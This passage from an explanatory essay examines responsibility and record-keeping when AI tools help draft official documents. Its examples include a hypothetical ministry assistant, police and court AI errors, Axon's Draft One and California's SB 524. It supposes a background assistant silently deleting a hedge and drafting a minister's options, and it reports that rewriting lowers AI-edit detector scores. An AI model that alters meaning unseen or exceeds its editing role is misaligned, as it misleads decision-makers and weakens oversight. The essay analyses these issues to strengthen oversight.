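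Detectors can also score lower on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller public version of EditLens. Its average F1 score across the three categories fell from 88.1 on its usual test set to 67.4 on emails. The best version of EditLens in Thai's own tests fell only from 90.4 to 86.6 on emails. Bao's new detector, also called MixDetect, scored 91.6 on the usual set and 86.5 on emails. None of these tests used government briefings.

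MixDetect also gives every word a score, which might help the official find the sentences she should check. It measures the share of words the AI has edited (Q) and the average strength of those edits (M) separately, then multiplies them to get an overall amount (S). S is 0.08 whether the assistant lightly changes 40% of the words, with an average strength of 0.2, or heavily rewrites 10%, with a strength of 0.8. S alone would therefore not distinguish polishing a whole briefing from rewriting its conclusions.

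MixDetect scores a random edited word higher than a random unedited one about 88.5% of the time. However, its training labels cover only the words that remain in the edited text, so deleted words have no label. EditLens has a similar weakness, because one of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used to train it treats a text as unchanged if an AI has only removed words from it. They also counted very small edits, such as an added comma, as fully human. Neither detector is likely to flag the deletion of the word "may" from a sentence.

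Both detectors respond to wording, so a person can change the result by rewriting. When people edited AI-generated text, MixDetect's score fell in 66.5% of cases in one collection and 96.8% in another. Thursday's sentence, "Most regions have seen shorter waits", would probably look human because an official wrote it, but the detector's result can't show that she took the definite claim from the assistant's draft.

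Detectors may be more useful for documents that arrive without any record. If a regional office's report scored high, the auditor would have a reason to ask how the office wrote it and whether any of the text came from an AI summary. The *EditLens* demonstration works best with at least 50 words, so she should test passages at least that long. Bao and colleagues warn against relying on such scores alone for serious decisions about authorship or misconduct, so after a high score she should request the office's drafts and logs before drawing any conclusion about its staff.

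## Who answers for the result, and what the law requires to be kept

When the minister relies on the briefing, she becomes answerable for its claim that waiting times have fallen, whoever or whatever removed the word "may". The origin of the claim may still matter, although whoever signs a text takes responsibility for all of it. Ministers have always signed papers that officials drafted, and judges have always issued orders that clerks helped to write, without anyone asking for a list of who wrote each sentence.

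Holding the signatory responsible for the text gives the parliamentary committee one person to question and gives that person a reason to check the text before she signs. It also removes an excuse, because a minister whose briefing marked the assistant's sentences could blame the software for any that proved false.

A minister who signs an official's paper can usually find out who drafted it and send for that person if a sentence worries her. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, however, official documents contained errors from AI tools and gave no sign that anyone had used AI. At least some of the people who had to answer for the documents did not know that AI had been used. All three cases involved prompted tools, where a person typed a request and used the answer, and none involved a background assistant. They are evidence about responsibility when records are missing, but little evidence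 of how often background assistants make mistakes.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. The group relied mainly on West Midlands Police. After public criticism it agreed to reconsider the decision on 24 October, and its chair asked the force to set out its evidence in writing. The force's report mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the episode for the Home Secretary. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed the match among eight inaccurate statements in the report.

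The match came from Microsoft Copilot. Guildford (2026), then chief constable, explained how in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee. The committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) records what he had told MPs earlier.

| Date | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to research when Maccabi Tel Aviv last played in the UK, and the result goes by email to the "silver" commander, who is planning the operation |
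| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeats it at the first meeting of the senior "gold" command; the silver commander also notes it in his plan |
| 23 October | It appears in the written report for the safety group |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that it came from "social media scraping", not AI |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that it came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI |
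| 9 January | He learns that it came from Copilot |

By October the claim had passed through an email, a plan and a meeting, so it looked like any other piece of police information. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it.

The AI's role came to light because someone in the force told the inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination". According to the committee, people inside the force knew this by 6 January but had not told Guildford. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for failing to look into the evidence before he returned. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

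The email and the plan survived, so Guildford could eventually trace how the claim moved from one document to the next. But no note of its source seems to have stayed with it. The loss of another record did more damage to the inquiry. An officer took handwritten notes of a video meeting with Dutch police on 1 October, put them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam.

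People made some of the report's errors without AI. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford later described as a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. A tag for AI-generated text would have marked the West Ham match but not the figure of 5,000. Cooke also concluded that confirmation bias about the Maccabi supporters had influenced the force's assessment, which a record of who typed what would not reveal.

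The false match may also have had little effect on the ban, because the group first made its decision on 16 October, before it received the written report. Other AI-generated claims could have mattered more. The committee understood that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable information about Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search.

The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating five people over the report, whereas the signatory argument would focus on the chief constable. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating whether Guildford had failed to ensure due diligence over the report, and whether a senior officer who led its compilation had failed to ensure its accuracy. It is also examining an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two more officers face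 lesser allegations. By the time of the announcement, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. These are only allegations, and the IOPC stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

### Two American judges and a consultancy

Two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew rulings in 2025 after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that the rulings misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Court orders bind the parties, so relying on AI to draft them was more serious than a minister relying on a briefing.

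The litigants found the errors but could only guess what had caused them. The judges confirmed the cause in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to ask. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and FedScoop quotes the judge as saying the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure". In Wingate's chambers, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft from information in the case file. An early draft then reached the public docket without the usual review by several lawyers.

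The two chambers lacked different records. Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* reports that Neals already banned generative AI from research and drafting, but had told staff the rule only by word of mouth. No one had told him that the draft broke it. He has since put the rule in writing. Wingate's chambers had a proper review procedure, but apparently nothing that stopped an unreviewed draft from going out.

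Responding in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley makes the signatory argument. He accepts that blaming an intern and a clerk helps to explain the errors, but says that it "ultimately doesn't matter", since a lawyer couldn't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. That is a good answer to who is responsible, but the explanation does matter for preventing the next error. A written ban on AI would not have ensured that Wingate's draft was reviewed, and a stricter review procedure might not have revealed to Neals where his intern's research came from.

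In the third case, Deloitte charged an Australian government department about A$440,000 for a report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected edition that October, Deloitte disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system. It also refunded part of the fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood.

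The first edition contained no disclosure of AI use and no record that someone had opened each cited work. Such a record would have been more useful than a disclosure, because a reader who knew only that Deloitte had used AI would still have had to check the whole reference list.

### What a signature does not settle

The cases support the signatory argument in one respect. Anyone who had looked up West Ham's fixtures, or searched for the cases and books in the other documents, would have found the errors without knowing that AI was involved. The Home Affairs Committee blamed a failure of "even basic due diligence" at West Midlands Police, and a labelling system cannot replace such checks.

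But these errors were unusually easy to confirm once someone looked. If pass 17 wrongly removed "may" from the ministry's briefing, the error would be harder to confirm than an invented match, because waiting times are real and may even have fallen. The minister can take full responsibility for the sentence in March and still be unable to tell the committee why it was wrong. If a standing instruction to tighten the prose caused the deletion, other briefings could contain the same kind of error, and her resignation would not correct them.

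When someone prompts a tool, at least one person also knows it was used. The inspectors learned about Copilot by interviewing someone who knew about the search, and the American judges could ask their staff. Pass 17 had no witness, so the minister would have to rely on the log.

Holding individuals responsible also assumes that they know the rules. In October 2026 the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct by accident where forces' AI policies are out of date or poorly explained. The IOPC (2026) is investigating a case at Derbyshire Constabulary, which allowed officers to use Copilot from May 2025 to help draft reports and summarise information, on condition that they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. A detective allegedly entered such data and used AI to create policy decisions, manage risk and justify decisions.

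Derbyshire's condition makes sense for a chatbot, where an officer chooses what to type. It would be hard to apply to an assistant with standing access to her mailbox, because the assistant reads sensitive messages without her entering anything. It would also be harder to distinguish drafting from deciding. The ministry's assistant had permission to edit a briefing, and by pass 20 it was writing the minister's options.

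The inspectorate's full report on the Birmingham match, published in September, calls on chief constables to put robust quality checks around AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report also says new guidance for safety advisory groups should cover declaring the use of AI tools and always having a person verify AI-generated material. Declaring the use of AI would at least have prompted someone to ask where the West Ham match came from.

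### Draft One and the missing first draft

American police forces have gone furthest in using AI to write official records. Draft One, made by Axon, writes the first version of a police report from a transcript of the audio from an officer's body-worn camera. The officer then edits the draft and submits it as her own report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation into what remains of the AI's draft afterwards. Axon's product manager for generative AI had said at a public discussion that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Prosecutors have to share relevant evidence with the defence, so each saved draft could be one more document to hand over and explain.

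EFF objected that nobody could then tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could tell whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time. Axon had promoted its audit log as the main safeguard, but EFF obtained examples and found that they revealed little about how officers used the tool.

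Axon's reply, quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, uses the signatory argument. The company said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. It designed Draft One to mirror existing police practice, in which forces save and disclose only the final, approved version of a report.

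An AI's draft is comparable to an officer's own rough draft only up to a point, because the officer was there and the AI was not. Suppose the final report has a suspect saying "I did it", and the recording is unclear. If the AI's draft had the same words, the officer may have accepted a mishearing. If the draft had "I didn't do it", she changed it, and a defence lawyer would want to ask her why. Only the draft can show how the words got into the report, even if the recording can help to settle what the suspect said.

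In a June 2025 question-and-answer document, Axon (2025) describes using a language model to summarise officers' edits to Draft One's text, then running a second pass to remove personal data. The company keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. They could help it improve the product, but they are no use to a court, which needs the actual wording from a particular case.

Axon now seems to offer some way of keeping the drafts, since its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) has a section on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". California had already made keeping the first draft compulsory.

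### What SB 524 requires

SB 524, a California law in force since January 2026, covers police reports written with AI. The state's public defenders' association sponsored it, and its listed opponents were two sheriffs' offices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), the version first introduced, would have required much more to be kept than the final text in *Penal Code section 13663*.

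| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Every draft before the final report | The first draft only |
| Edits | Every change the preparer makes to the AI's report | No duty to keep them |
| Audit trail | Who used AI, who changed the report, and the video used | Who used AI, and any video and audio used |
| Disclosure | A statement on each page, naming each AI program | A statement on each page or in the text, naming each AI program |
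| Officer's signature | No duty | The officer verifies that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true |

The agency must keep the first draft and the audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. Drafts do not count as the officer's own statement, so a defence lawyer could compare the draft with the report but could not treat the AI's words as something the officer had said.

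The amendments added the signature and removed the duty to record later changes. The law now clearly identifies the responsible person, which suits the signatory argument, but it is less helpful to someone trying to reconstruct the drafting. EFF, which supported the bill, expects the first draft to let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. That should work reasonably well when the AI writes once and one officer edits the result. But the law's definition covers only the "initial document", so if the officer generates three drafts and works from the third, the agency might preserve a version she never used.

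Cost doesn't seem to be a strong reason for keeping so little. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) cites an estimate that compliance could cost California's roughly 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total, or about $250 each. That estimate covers the narrower law, but text files are small, and a system that already saves the first draft could save the others.

The same analysis includes a paragraph about AI report-writing software, which the preceding sentence credits to Google's Gemini. A legislator could see exactly which words came from the AI and treat them with more caution. The credit worked because the analyst used Gemini once and kept its paragraph separate from the rest. The credit does not identify who checked the paragraph's claims.

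### Disclosure in court

California's courts have a weaker duty than its police. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. Staff and judges must take reasonable steps to check AI material for accuracy. They must also disclose the use of AI in work they provide to the public if the final version is entirely AI output.

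The word "entirely" exempts nearly all the work that needs attention. If a clerk rewrites one sentence of a 60-sentence AI-written notice, the rule no longer requires disclosure. This exemption seems more reasonable the more carefully someone edits a draft, but a trivial edit is enough to qualify for it.

The rule also excludes judges' work on deciding cases. Under a separate standard for that work, judges should consider whether to disclose AI use in what they provide to the public. Courts have begun to pilot an AI drafting tool called Learned Hand, and a California judge who used it for a ruling would have to decide for herself whether to tell the parties. Neither the rule nor the standard requires the court to keep the tool's draft, so if a litigant later found an invented quotation, the court would again have to ask its staff what happened.

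One reason to protect judges' drafts is that a judge might think less freely if the losing party could read conclusions she tried out and abandoned as wrong. A court could keep the AI's drafts confidential and release them only to an investigator, which would protect the judge's deliberations better than full publication and preserve more evidence than deletion.

### Why the EU's logging duties miss most office drafting

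The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed duties on logs and oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the ministry's assistant were a high-risk system, a 20-minute review of 120 changes on a Friday might be hard to defend as effective oversight.

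The briefing almost certainly falls outside these duties. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential public services, so it could include an assistant that assessed whether individual patients qualified for a public health service. Although a minister who receives a briefing on average waiting times may go on to close clinics that thousands of people use, the assistant that wrote it makes no decision about any individual.

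Even in the listed areas, Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption can apply when a system only prepares for an assessment, or improves work that a person has already completed, as long as it does not profile people. Much office drafting fits one of these descriptions. The exemption sensibly spares simple tools such as spelling checkers from logging and oversight rules. But it rests on the assumption that preparation has little influence on the result, and an assistant can greatly influence the result by omitting an option from a briefing.

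The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, gave organisations that do fall under the high-risk duties longer to prepare. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so an auditor reviewing a briefing from September 2026 could not rely on them.

Article 50 covers a wider range of systems. Since August 2026, organisations have had to disclose when AI generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

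This exception puts the signatory argument into law. It has some logic, because a newspaper that checks an article and stands behind it protects readers more than a label would. But the exception does not specify how thorough the review must be. If the ministry published its briefing, the senior official's 20-minute review could remove the duty to label it, whether or not she looked at the sentence from pass 17. The internal version sent to the minister needs no label under Article 50 because the ministry doesn't publish it.

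Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the meaning of what the user supplied are exempt. Deleting "may" changes the meaning of a sentence, even though it looks like standard editing. A provider would have to decide in advance whether its tool was exempt, but a background assistant does both exempt and non-exempt work in the same pass.

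### Public records and personal data

Public-records law applies to the briefing more directly than AI law does, because a ministry must document its decisions however it writes them. The difficulty is deciding which drafts count as part of that documentation.

A US National Archives regulation requires agencies to keep some working files, such as preliminary drafts, as records. An agency must keep a file if someone circulated it to other staff for official purposes, such as comment or approval, and it contains unique information that helps to explain how the agency reached its decisions. This would cover a draft with a director's objections in the margin, but usually not an official's rough first attempt.

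The test does not fit the assistant's passes well. Nobody circulated the version that pass 17 produced, but the two officials could read it and build on it in a shared file. It contained no comments or annotations. Its only unique information was that a word was missing, which is meaningful only if the ministry also keeps the previous version. The US National Archives also allows agencies to destroy many intermediate files once the final record exists and the agency has no further business need for the files. A records manager who treated the versions from the 30 passes as intermediate files could delete them all in good faith.

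In Britain, the Archives and Records Association has used the West Midlands case to argue for enforceable law on police records. Its *Urgent action needed on police records* says the Home Office considers its 2023 code of practice sufficient and intends to review it in 2028. The association is concerned about more than AI, and the lost notes of the Dutch meeting are a good reason to be. If officials don't preserve the notes they take themselves, a rule about AI drafts will do little to improve their records.

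Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office emphasised in its January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. The ministry therefore can't solve its records problem by keeping every email the assistant opened, and it is responsible for the assistant having opened them. It would need to decide, preferably before the assistant's first pass, which evidence it requires and how long it can justify keeping it.

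### Finding the first draft among 30 passes

If a legislature copied SB 524 and applied it to ministerial briefings, the ministry would have to keep the "first draft", which the California law defines as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The ministry has no such document, because the assistant worked from a draft that already contained officials' text, so a strict reading would let the ministry keep nothing.

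A generous reading would allow several candidates, and they would tell the committee different things.

| Version kept | Wording of the sentence | What the committee could learn by comparing it with the final briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before pass 1 | "may have fallen" | The caution disappeared during the week, but not when, or who removed it |
| Monday, after pass 1 | "may have fallen" | The same, along with the effect of the officials' and the assistant's later work |
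| Wednesday, after pass 17 | "have fallen" | Nothing about the deletion, because both versions lack "may" |
| Friday, as the senior official opened it | "have fallen" | What she changed during her review |

Monday's text is the most useful of these for finding the deletion, although it is the least clearly an AI draft. Friday's version is the best evidence about the review. Neither would show that pass 20's reliance on the wording from pass 17 removed the minister's option of waiting for the last hospitals.

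The audit trail that SB 524 requires would add little here. It must identify the person who used AI to create the report, but pass 17 started automatically on a schedule. The ministry could name the official who set up the assistant or the one whose account it used, but perhaps neither of them saw the sentence. The trail must also identify the recordings used for the report. A similar requirement for the ministry could cover the hospital returns, but it would be of little use in March unless the trail also had to specify the version of each return.

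For continuous drafting, a law could require that the text before and after every AI edit be kept, instead of a first draft, along with the version the reviewer received and the version the minister used. These versions would take far less storage than the log's copies of emails and hospital returns.

The ministry might still resist for the reason Axon's manager gave. A committee, a court or a journalist could ask for any saved version, and a newspaper could print an awkward sentence that was in the draft for only 90 minutes. Officials might then move their real discussions to telephone calls, which would leave a worse record than before. A law could reduce this risk by restricting access to intermediate versions and by stating, as California's does, that a draft is not the signatory's statement.

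The retention period should be chosen as carefully as the versions to keep. A six-month minimum like the AI Act's would let the ministry delete the log of pass 17 on 9 March 2027, while the briefing stayed in the archive. SB 524's rule is better suited to an inquiry because it requires the drafting evidence to be kept for as long as the document people relied on.
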